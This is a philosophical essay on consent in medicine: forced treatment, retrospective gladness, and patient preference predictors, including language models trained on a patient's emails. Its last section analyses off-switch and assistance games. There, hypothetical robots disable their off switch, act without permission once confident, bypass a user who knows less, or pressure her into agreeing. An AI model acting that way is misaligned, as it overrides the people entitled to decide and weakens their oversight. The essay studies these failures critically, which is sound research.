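Doctors in an emergency don't need to rely on later consent. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten discusses Mill's example of an unsafe bridge. Ten says that if you pull a man back from the bridge and he condemns you for it, you did no wrong as long as you didn't know he would object, but you would do wrong if you interfered again. A doctor could use the same argument to defend treating a man who arrives in shock, but it would not cover the months of treatment that followed in Cowart's case, because he kept telling his doctors that he objected.

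### When the treatment produces the approval

If a hospital gave its patients a drug that made them grateful for their treatment, their gratitude would not justify the treatment. Carter's exception for warped preferences covers this case. Without that exception, anyone able to change what people want, as some AI systems may be, could justify their conduct by making people approve of it.

Chwang replies that brainwashing also invalidates consent given in advance. If I brainwash you today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, it would still be wrong for me to operate. So he thinks the problem is how someone came to consent, not when. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reason, but if you drag a pedestrian away from a dangerous bridge, he can still judge for himself whether to thank you. Chwang admits that upbringing is harder to classify, because parents restrict their children and also teach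 them the values they will later use to judge those restrictions. He leaves open which ways of influencing people are acceptable.

Ordinary medical treatment doesn't bypass anyone's reason, so this reply works in Ruth's case. But her doctors should still be careful about what they infer from patients like her, because they can ask only survivors whether the pain was worth it. Other patients may have gone through months of the same pain and then died.

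Patients still on the ward may also keep their objections to themselves. Cowart told Parsi (2001), in *Through the Patient's Eyes*, that patients worry they might not get the best care if they disagree with a doctor or make him angry. A patient who depends on the staff for morphine has a good reason to tell them they are doing the right thing.

### Being glad of the result

Husak describes a man whose wife leaves him for someone else and breaks his heart. Later he marries a woman he adores even more, and decides his first wife did him a favour. Suppose the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation. His first wife could hardly claim that he has now consented because he is glad she left.

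Chwang gives a similar case. A prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. Once you find out, you can be glad that he did it and still ask him to pay for your ruined belongings.

A defender of Cowart's doctors might say that the benefit in these other cases was accidental, whereas the doctors meant to save Cowart's life and had no gentler way to do it. The defender might then ask how Cowart can be glad to be alive but object to the only treatment that could have saved him.

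Cowart can be glad that he was treated and still think that nobody had the right to treat him. Suppose that a company illegally dismisses a woman for being pregnant, and she starts a business that makes her happier than she has ever been. She would never have started it otherwise, so she doesn't wish that she had kept her job, but she can still sue. It would not help the company to show that it dismissed her in the sincere hope that she would do something better with her life.

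Chwang accepts that gratitude is not consent, so he relies instead on the patient's not minding. This makes his theory more coherent but much less useful to doctors. They can often predict that a patient will be glad to be alive, but it is harder to predict that she will not mind that they forced her. Cowart was later glad to be alive, but he still minded that his doctors had forced treatment on him.

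Husak thinks the father's treatment of Billy is justified because it is reasonable, whether or not Billy consents, then or later. It is a small intrusion with a valuable aim, it is likely to work, Billy is badly placed to decide, and his father is the right person to interfere. Husak doesn't require every case to meet all these conditions, but he thinks an interference becomes harder to justify as it falls short of them. Cowart's doctors had a valuable aim and achieved it, but the intrusion was enormous and their patient was a competent adult.

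### Why "I'll be glad I did it" can be bad reasoning

Doctors who expect a patient to be glad may be thinking less about permission than about what is best for him. This seems sensible, since people often decide what to do by considering what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Harman describes choosing between working on a paper and going out to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

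She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad she did not wait. She will not be deceiving herself, because it is reasonable for a mother to be glad that her child exists. But she should wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

If she waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad about that too. Harman also has a counterexample to the idea that she should choose whatever would make her *more* glad. Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but she would love the child so much that she could not bear the thought of being without it. If she sensibly decides against a fifth child, she will be much more mildly glad.

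Harman blames a tempting principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you can tell that you will reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse at judging it, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because what is true does not change in the meantime, so you can treat your better-informed future self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. The girl does not love her child yet, so she lacks the mother's reason for being glad.

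Harman also applies this to parents who must decide whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they may come to love a deaf adult whose personality deafness has greatly shaped, and reasonably not wish they had chosen differently. She thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because deafness limits a person's life in important ways. Many deaf people would dispute that, but they could accept her more modest claim that the parents' future gladness does not settle whether to choose the implant.

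Her own reasoning about the paper was good because working was the better choice, which was also why she would be glad of it. Being glad of a choice is usually evidence that it was the better one, but the evidence is weaker when the gladness results from misleading information, from attachment to a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

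Harman does not discuss Cowart, but her argument helps to explain his attitudes. He met his wife and built his career after the treatment, and it would be natural for them to make him glad he survived. His gladness is good evidence that a blind man with terrible burns can have a life worth living, which he may have doubted in 1973, but it is weaker evidence that this life was worth 14 months of agony.

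By the time Cowart was glad, the agony was also behind him. Harman discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a patient who wakes up on Sunday and can't remember whether he had a very painful operation the day before or is about to have a less painful one. He hopes he has already had the worse operation, because then it is over. On Thursday, he would have chosen the milder one. Some philosophers call this bias towards the future irrational, but Harman argues that it can be reasonable to prefer one thing on Thursday and the other on Sunday. Cowart could likewise have been reasonable both when he refused the pain that lay ahead and when he was glad, years later, that it was over.

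Even when this kind of reasoning is good, it shows only that one choice is better than another, and Anna Mohr's surgeon may also have been right about which choice was better.

### Holt's second child

Cowart never came to approve of the treatment his doctors forced on him. By contrast, Holt, in Pettigrew's essay on the Blog of the APA, has a child under pressure from a partner and from society but comes to value being a parent. Holt's view changes through having to pay close attention to raising the child. Holt had thought imaginative play dull and repetitive, but comes to see it as a way of forming a bond. Holt also used to regard correcting a child as authoritarian, but now sees it as helping the child discover who they want to be.

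Pettigrew compares this with an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A woman thinks her daughter-in-law is noisy and undignified, but after careful reflection finds her cheerful and spontaneous. He argues that both people changed their minds by paying attention to what they were judging. He concludes that preferences formed this way can support fully effective consent, even if unjust pressure led to them.

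Pettigrew contrasts Holt with a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation because her society has taught her that only productive lives have value. She may have some freedom to make up her own mind, but she has never come across another way of thinking about illness and work. He doubts that her consent is fully effective.

His verdict on Holt concerns a *second* child. He does not say that Holt's change of heart makes the first agreement valid. Harman's argument gives a reason to treat the two children differently. Holt may be glad about the first child largely out of love for that child, and such gladness is poor evidence that having the child was a good idea. But Holt cannot love a second child who does not yet exist, so the wish for one has to rest on something else, such as what Holt has learned about being a parent.

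Holt's attention may be less free than Pettigrew suggests. A parent can't return the child, and has strong reason to find the games rewarding. Neighbours who used to disapprove of Holt may now be friendly. Pettigrew himself notes that people sometimes come to prefer whatever they think they can get, and that they rationalise choices after making them. Holt might find it hard to tell whether this has happened.

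Holt's partner is even less well placed to tell, because the partner wanted a child all along. The partner should ask Holt about having a second child without assuming the answer from Holt's happiness with the first. If Holt freely says yes, they may try for another baby, but the partner may still owe Holt an apology for how they came to have the first.

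## Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient about her treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. She survived, but lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

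*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important medical decision when one is needed. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for them.

In many countries the surrogate must make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. A man whose sister is in a coma should ask whether she would have chosen dialysis, not whether he would want it himself or whether it would be best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that people should act on the answer. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

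### How often relatives guess correctly

To test surrogates, researchers put the same imagined situation to the patient and the surrogate. In one study, the patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. She says what she would have told the doctor had he asked whether to revive her if her heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer.

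In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of the 16 studies of this kind published in English. The studies covered 151 situations, over 90% of them involving treatment to save or sustain life, and compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time.

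*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58% of the time if the patient had dementia. Surrogates are thus least accurate about the sort of condition in which they are likely to have to decide. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates' accuracy as hovering around chance, which would be 50%. This is nearly true of the dementia scenarios, but it understates their average accuracy.

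The obvious ways to make surrogates more accurate don't seem to work. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those appointed by law, and discussing the patient's preferences did not help either. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Leaving the decision to doctors would probably be worse, because several studies found them less accurate than surrogates.

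One explanation is that people assume their relatives are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would.

### From national surveys to a patient's own emails

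Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a crude rule could predict patients' choices as accurately as the surrogates did. Surveys had found that most Americans would rather not be kept alive if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults said this about a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would accept life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of regaining those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it.

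The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The test favoured the rule because the researchers left out health states that the surveys did not cover. It is still surprising that husbands, wives and children did no better than a rule that took no account of who the patient was.

Even if the rule and relatives are equally accurate on average, they can be wrong about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient who would want doctors to keep her alive in a permanent coma, but her husband may know that she would want this. A patient with unusual wishes therefore has more reason than a typical patient to want a relative to decide.

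In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined tool, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of people which treatments they would choose in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then use the correlations between these characteristics and people's choices to estimate what a particular patient would choose. It might show that most young women with a background like S's would not want artificial feeding to continue.

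Earp's 2024 paper, whose co-authors include Rid and Wendler, proposes a personalised version. Developers would take a large language model, already trained on vast amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model might infer that S would want artificial feeding even if most women like her would not. It would also estimate how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

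Using the personalised predictor also requires permission, since it would draw on private messages. Earp and colleagues would ideally get it from the patient in advance, and otherwise from her surrogate. They also mention using only public information or going ahead without consent, but do not take a position on what to do when the patient has not agreed.

### What the tests show so far

Nobody has yet published a test of the language model that Earp and colleagues proposed. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they say they are still working on a prototype. Starke, Schopp and colleagues ran the closest test in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. They trained one model on demographic data, a second on data likely to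 be in medical records, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. Each model predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

All three models predicted this more accurately than the participants' own partners did. The best model averaged 70.6% accuracy when repeatedly trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, so it was wrong about nearly three people in ten. The comparison with partners is good evidence because it concerns the same people and the same question. The 70.6% is not comparable with the 68% from the earlier review, which covered different situations.

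Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study from Stanford and Google DeepMind, in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and used language models to simulate them. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's figure is relative to how consistently people answer. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, a simulation that does 85% as well is right only 68% of the time. The survey also did not cover life-saving treatment.

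Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warned that a personalised model might revert to views common in its original training data, even if the patient thought the opposite. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers train the model further, which they will have to test. Other critics point out that people show a polished version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues accept this, but note that people may also try to make a good impression when they fill in forms about their care.

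Checking the predictions is a harder problem, because nobody can ask S what she would have chosen. Even if a patient recovers, her illness may have changed her answer. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with what healthy people say they would choose in imaginary situations, but those people might choose differently if they actually faced life on a ventilator.

### A hypothetical contract is no contract

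Suppose these problems are solved and a model always correctly predicts what patients would choose. If it predicts that a patient would agree to an operation, has she given her surgeon permission?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) raised a similar question about politics. John Rawls had argued that the principles of justice are those people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if a woman would have sold you her piano for £200 last spring, you can't take it today and leave her the money. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, says that social contract theorists have since used imagined agreements mainly to justify principles, and have said less about how such agreements could bind anyone.

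Enoch applies Dworkin's point to consent, and adds that a runner does not get a medal for a race she would have won had she entered. A perfect prediction therefore doesn't give the surgeon the patient's permission. He may still be justified in operating, but that justification needs to be explained.

Enoch thinks an unconscious patient's hypothetical consent can be part of the explanation. It can help others avoid treating her in ways that conflict with her deepest commitments, but it can't give her the final say. She still has those commitments, even though she can't act on them. So hypothetical consent may matter a great deal when doctors are considering a transfusion, but hardly at all when Enoch wants the salt.

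He also argues that what a patient would have chosen can make a moral difference without settling what is permissible. If boxing is wrong, a boxer's consent may not make it permissible to punch him, but the punch is surely less wrong than if he had never entered the ring. Similarly, a doctor who wrongly treats an unconscious patient might do a less serious wrong if the patient would have agreed than if she would have refused.

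### Wanting to live and refusing blood

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who will die without a blood transfusion. Neither has consented, and survival would be equally good for both. One would agree to the transfusion, but the other, a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against it, would refuse. Enoch is sure that this makes some moral difference, but less sure that it makes the transfusion permissible for the first patient and impermissible for the second.

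The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if doctors should not give the believer blood, this is because surviving that way would be bad for her. Enoch disagrees. The believer herself might accept that she would be better off alive and still regard the transfusion as forbidden.

She might even want the transfusion. She may have a small son she longs to see grow up, and she would envy patients who can accept blood with a clear conscience. A model that correctly predicted her desires would therefore predict that she wants the transfusion, even though a model that correctly predicted her decision would predict a refusal. If her doctors relied on the prediction of her desires, they would be acting on a desire she had decided not to act on, as Bob would with Alice. Haslanger's test, whether the person would consent, gives the right answer here.

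The two predictions can also differ the other way round. A man who hates hospitals may not want an operation but would agree to have his appendix out rather than die.

People who build predictors therefore have to decide what to predict. Developers of a resuscitation tool, writing for BMJ, asked whether to train it on the instructions patients had in their records, the instructions they would have wanted, or the instructions that patient and doctor would have agreed on after a discussion. The last is the closest to consent, though a doctor's influence might change the answer.

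A language model trained on someone's emails may be especially likely to treat desires as decisions, because people write far more about what they hope for and dread than about what they would consent to. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that cites a 1990 email in which John, sad that his friend's father can't communicate after a stroke, says he would never want to be kept alive like that. They call this a relevant but not decisive reason to withhold treatment. John may have made up his mind or only been horrified by what he saw, so his relatives should find out whether he ever said it again when he was calmer.

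### Fear of needles

Another critic, Ben Schwan, asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues favor the choice that best fits her values. They think doctors should not withhold drugs from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped her from consenting to an injection.

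They are surely right about the needle, but a doctor can reach the same conclusion by asking more carefully whether the patient would consent to an injection given while she is unconscious. She won't feel the needle or see it coming, and many people who would refuse an injection while awake would gladly agree to one then. The doctor therefore need not set aside what the patient would choose.

Setting aside a predicted refusal is risky. A doctor who thinks the believer's religion is only an irrational fear could say that the believer's deeper values favour the transfusion, since she loves her son. Dax Cowart's doctors could have made a similar claim about the life he would come to value. If a patient would still refuse after considering that she will be unconscious, a prediction about her values should not replace her predicted refusal unless there is good evidence that she could not have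 decided competently.

### The objection that statistics are not about her

Some philosophers think even an accurate predictor can fail to respect the patient. Nathaniel Sharadin complained that Rid and Wendler's tool treats people's preferences as determined by their demographic group. He compared this to a legal problem in which a blue bus kills a man and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think this statistic alone should not make the company liable, because it isn't evidence of how that company's drivers behaved.

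Stephen John objects to predictors that rely on facts the patient would not count as reasons. Jane, for example, is elderly and has been an observant Catholic all her life. She may regard her religion, but not her age, as a reason to choose a treatment. John thinks a predictor that relies on both bases her care partly on something that does not fit her understanding of herself.

E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler replied in 2022 that both objections confuse evidence with reasons. If being born in the Midwest correlates with refusing aggressive treatment, a patient's birthplace is evidence about her choice. Doctors can use that evidence without assuming that her birthplace caused her choice, left her unable to choose differently, or would have seemed to her a good reason. They also distinguish hospitals from courts. A court presumes that the company is not liable until someone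 proves otherwise, but doctors would use the predictor mainly when there is no default treatment and they have to choose one.

This is a good answer to Sharadin. If a doctor knows nothing else about a patient, ignoring the statistics and tossing a coin is hardly more respectful than using them. Relying on the statistics would be disrespectful if the patient's sister had good evidence that the patient was an exception, but Jardas and his co-authors want doctors to consider such evidence too.

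John's objection has less force against the personalised predictor, which could draw on what Jane wrote about her faith. Earp and colleagues add that a daughter may accurately report her mother's choice without knowing the reasons for it, and nobody thinks the daughter is being disrespectful.

Jardas and his co-authors also discuss a patient called Tilquin, who did not want anyone to consider her birthplace when making decisions for her. The prediction has a 75% chance of being right if her surrogate enters her birthplace into the predictor, and a 55% chance if he leaves it out. They think using her birthplace would better respect her autonomy, which concerns what happens in her own life, but would go against her wishes about how others decide for her.

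It seems odd to exclude those wishes from her autonomy. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds much of the trio's defence convincing, but argues that people's preferences about how others predict their preferences raise a separate autonomy objection. If Tilquin told her surrogate not to use her birthplace, she made a decision about her own care while she could, and he should follow it even if that makes the prediction worse. If she merely disliked the idea, he could reasonably wonder whether she would still have objected when her life depended on it.

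Most people seem willing to let doctors use a predictor. In a survey that Jardas and his co-authors cite, nearly 80% of patients wanted one if it would make their surrogates more accurate, and 15% did not want one at all. Most of those in favour wanted their family to receive the prediction without being bound by it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests. The surrogates tended to think that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, which is hard to accept if the patient left instructions.

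### Why prediction matters more when nobody can ask

Doctors have a better reason to rely on a prediction when an unconscious patient can't be woken, because the alternative is usually another prediction. Anna Mohr's surgeon could have woken her and asked. Nobody could wake S, so her doctors had to rely on somebody's guess, and an accurate guess is better. A company that wants a user's data has much less excuse for guessing, since it can usually ask.

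Doctors also can't avoid acting. Whether they feed S or stop feeding her, they do something she has not agreed to, whereas the neighbour who wanted a bicycle could have left it where it was. This argument doesn't apply when a patient will wake tomorrow and the operation can wait, and then the doctors should wait.

A prediction also deserves less weight than a decision the patient made earlier. If the Christian Scientist carried a signed card refusing blood, her doctors would not need to predict her choice, and they would not be entitled to ignore the card even if a model found signs of doubt in her emails.

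Even where prediction is appropriate, somebody has to decide how to use it. If a model gave a 70% chance that S would refuse further feeding, her parents could fairly point out that she might be among the other 30%, and that stopping would be irreversible. Her husband could reply that continuing might keep her for decades in a state she would have hated. The prediction doesn't settle which mistake is worse. It might also sound too certain, since language models often write confidently whatever the evidence. Earp and colleagues therefore want developers to find ways for the model to state its uncertainty.

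Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a model could draft a person's advance instructions while she can still correct them. This may be one of the best uses for a predictor. S could have read the draft, crossed out what was wrong and signed the rest. Her husband and parents would then have known what she chose, though they might still have disagreed about whether she had chosen well.

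## A machine that asks only while it is unsure: the off-switch game

A patient preference predictor is useful because the patient cannot answer, but engineers also build machines that learn the wants of people who can. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a model to show that such a machine has a reason to wait for a person's decision only while it is unsure what that person wants.

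### Learning what a person wants

Engineers often give a machine a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the machine picks the actions with the highest expected score. A good formula is hard to write. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, for example, can score best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the machine learn the formula instead. It describes a game in which a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward function, but only she knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each function she might have, and revises these probabilities as it observes her. Researchers now call this an assistance game. If she wants coffee every morning, for example, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

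The person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that can interpret her choice makes 50 of each, worth 50.

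Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call the robot's turn the deployment phase, in which it acts without supervision. The woman has shown it what she likes, but she has not agreed to what it does next. Few people would object to a surprise box of staples, but the mathematics would be the same if the robot had learned that she likes short hair and started cutting hers.

Assistance games are still mostly theory. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and small grid worlds with unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution, but only for problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds.

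### Act, stop or wait

Later in 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used this framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering one action. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let U be the action's value to her, where nothing happening has value 0. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], the average value of the better option in each possible case. A robot that decides alone must choose the same option for all the cases, so its decision is worth only max(E[U],0).

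Suppose a household robot is considering taking some old boxes from a woman's garage to the dump. With probability 0.9, she would be glad of the space and the trip is worth +10; with probability 0.1, the boxes hold letters she treasures and the trip is worth −20. The expected value of acting without asking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits for her answer, she says yes in the first case and no in the second, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain of 2 is the expected loss that her refusal would prevent.

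As the robot learns more about her, the gain from waiting shrinks. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. At a probability of 1, both are worth 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad for her. This is attractive for safety because the robot's aim of serving her better gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone, so no engineer has to force it to.

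However, the result assumes that asking has no downside. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed the main results depend on this assumption. Suppose each interruption makes the outcome worse for the woman by 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, the robot still asks, because asking is worth 8.5 and acting 7. At 0.99, asking is worth 9.4 and acting 9.7, so it takes the boxes to the dump without asking. It stops asking when the probability rises above 0.975.

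*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through a similar example from Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley researchers, in which an AI assistant might book its user an expensive hotel. If the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking outright is worth 10 on average and proposing it first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing it first is worth 40.5. Asking would then have no net benefit if the interruption made her worse off by 0.5.

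In this model, the person's answer has value only as information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors show this by considering a person whose choice is random and unrelated to U. The robot then never does better by waiting for her answer than by choosing the best option itself. But the boxes belong to the woman, and she is entitled to decide about them by tossing a coin. If she says no because the coin came up tails, the robot may not take them, even though her answer carries no information about what she wants.

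### Mistaken people and well-informed machines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who does not always choose what is best for her. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They show that when the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C). Here π′ measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value to her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is larger when the robot is less sure and her choices follow her interests more closely.

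The boxes show how little error it takes for the robot to stop asking. Suppose again that asking carries no penalty, but that the woman sometimes gives the answer that is worse for her. At 0.9 the robot stops asking if she errs more than about 18% of the time, and at 0.99 if she errs more than about 2%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the person is not fully rational, a robot without any uncertainty will disable its switch.

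Most competent adults probably get more than one decision in fifty wrong, and they are still entitled to decide. A toddler should be denied the switch because he cannot understand the decision. The model treats incompetence only as a high rate of error, so it cannot represent that reason separately. Dax Cowart's doctors could have used the model to argue that he was likely to be wrong about whether his life would be worth living, without showing that he was incompetent.

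Garber and colleagues show that a robot may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if it has information that she lacks. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new version has a payoff of -1, while running new code on the old version crashes the computer, for a payoff of -5. If all the combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits for her decision, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the expected payoff is 1.75. This second policy is optimal, and it bypasses her half the time.

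They also prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without loss, and that if the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. The same holds if one of them can tell the other everything. This makes sense as advice about who will decide best, but it gives the decision to whoever is better informed. Anna Mohr's authority over her ear did not depend on knowing more about ears than her surgeon did. Yet under these results, either of them could have decided if Williams had told her everything he saw, or if she had told him everything she wanted.

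The robot might also find out what it needs without asking. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that if the robot can learn from sources other than the person's decision, it may have a reason to disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide. In the garage, it could open the boxes and read the letters. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this point between Russell's group and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works. The institute objects that a machine which has learned all it can about people's preferences has no further reason to defer to them.

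A defender can answer that a machine which has correctly learned what people want will do no harm by going ahead. That may be a good answer to the worry about disaster, but it doesn't address the worry about permission. The machine would know what people want without having their permission, like the neighbour who knew that the bicycle's owner would gladly lend it.

### Permission as a limit on action

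A designer could instead make permission a constraint. The robot has a set of permitted acts and chooses the one with the highest expected value for the person. Learning about her wants changes these expected values, but the set changes only when she grants or withdraws permission.

At the start, the robot in the garage may leave the boxes alone or ask about them, but it may not take them to the dump. If it does not ask, the boxes stay where they are, which is worth 0. The table shows the gain from asking, after subtracting a penalty of 0.5, compared with the best the robot could do without asking.

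| Probability that she wants the boxes gone | Off-switch game | Permission as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| **0.99** | −0.3 | 9.4 |
| **1** | −0.5 | 9.5 |

In the off-switch game, a robot that is already fairly sure she wants the boxes gone has less reason to ask as it becomes surer. Under the constraint, becoming surer gives it more reason to ask, because asking is the only way it can get her the empty garage.

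Under the constraint, her wants still determine which requests are worth making and which of the permitted acts the robot should choose. If she agrees and the robot then finds a bundle of letters, it should check with her before driving to the dump, because she would probably hate for it to take them even though it may have permission. Sally Haslanger made a similar point about Bob, who had Alice's permission to have sex with her, which did not settle whether he should when she was reluctant.

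*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets out a design of this kind, which separates the limits on an AI system from the system's estimate of what people value. The paper calls these limits "hard constraints, not preferences". Two parts of the software that do not learn, a "consent gate" and an "action firewall", enforce the limits, which change only with explicit approval. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a partial version, with fixed gates around the most sensitive actions and flexible reasoning elsewhere.

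Other researchers want a machine to accept shutdown even when it is sure of its goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proposal by Nayebi that ranks the machine's goals so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites one by Thornley, in which the machine has no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. Either might make a robot easier to stop, but a robot that never resists its off switch could still empty the garage while its owner is at work.

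The off-switch game's greatest strength is that its robot has nothing to gain from a yes the woman does not mean. If it pesters her until she agrees, it learns nothing about the letters. Under the constraint, a robot that puts the probability at 0.99 has much to gain from getting her to say yes, so it might ask when she is tired or not mention that the dump crushes everything on arrival. It might also get round the rule by persuading her neighbour to take the boxes. A designer therefore has to restrict how the robot asks as well as what it does. It would also be sensible to keep the robot unsure what she wants, so that it has two reasons to consult her.

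Even with the constraint, the robot still has to guess. If the woman says "I must get rid of all this", it has to judge whether she was giving an instruction or just grumbling. But it is then judging what she said and meant by it, not what she would like. Canadian courts make the same distinction when a man claims that he mistakenly believed in consent.

### The wish to be asked

Someone who thinks that wants are enough could reply that people want to be asked before a robot throws away their things, so a model that leaves this out is a bad model of what they want. On this view, a robot with a complete model would ask for permission without needing a separate rule.

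The reply works in the original example. Let m be how much the woman would mind if the robot took the boxes without asking. At 0.99, asking is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.7 − m, so if m is more than 0.3, the robot asks. Many people would mind much more than that.

But her wish can then be outweighed. Suppose the boxes are mouldy and making her ill. The robot is certain that she would be better off by 10 without them, and that she would refuse if asked, out of a sentimentality she will later regret. Asking would achieve nothing, while taking the boxes without asking would achieve 10 − m, where m is how much she would mind. So the robot takes them unless she would mind by at least 10. The more good it could do by ignoring her, the less her wish protects her, even though people most need their refusals to count in cases like this.

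The reply also gives less protection to people who mind less. A woman whose family taught her never to make a fuss might have an m of only 0.2, so the robot would clear her garage without asking but would ask her more assertive neighbour first. It is hard to believe that she has less right to her own boxes.

A defender could give everyone's wish to be asked so much weight that nothing outweighs it, however little they mind not being asked. The robot would then behave as it does under the constraint. But the weight would no longer measure what anyone wants. The designer would have set it that high because the decision belongs to the owner.

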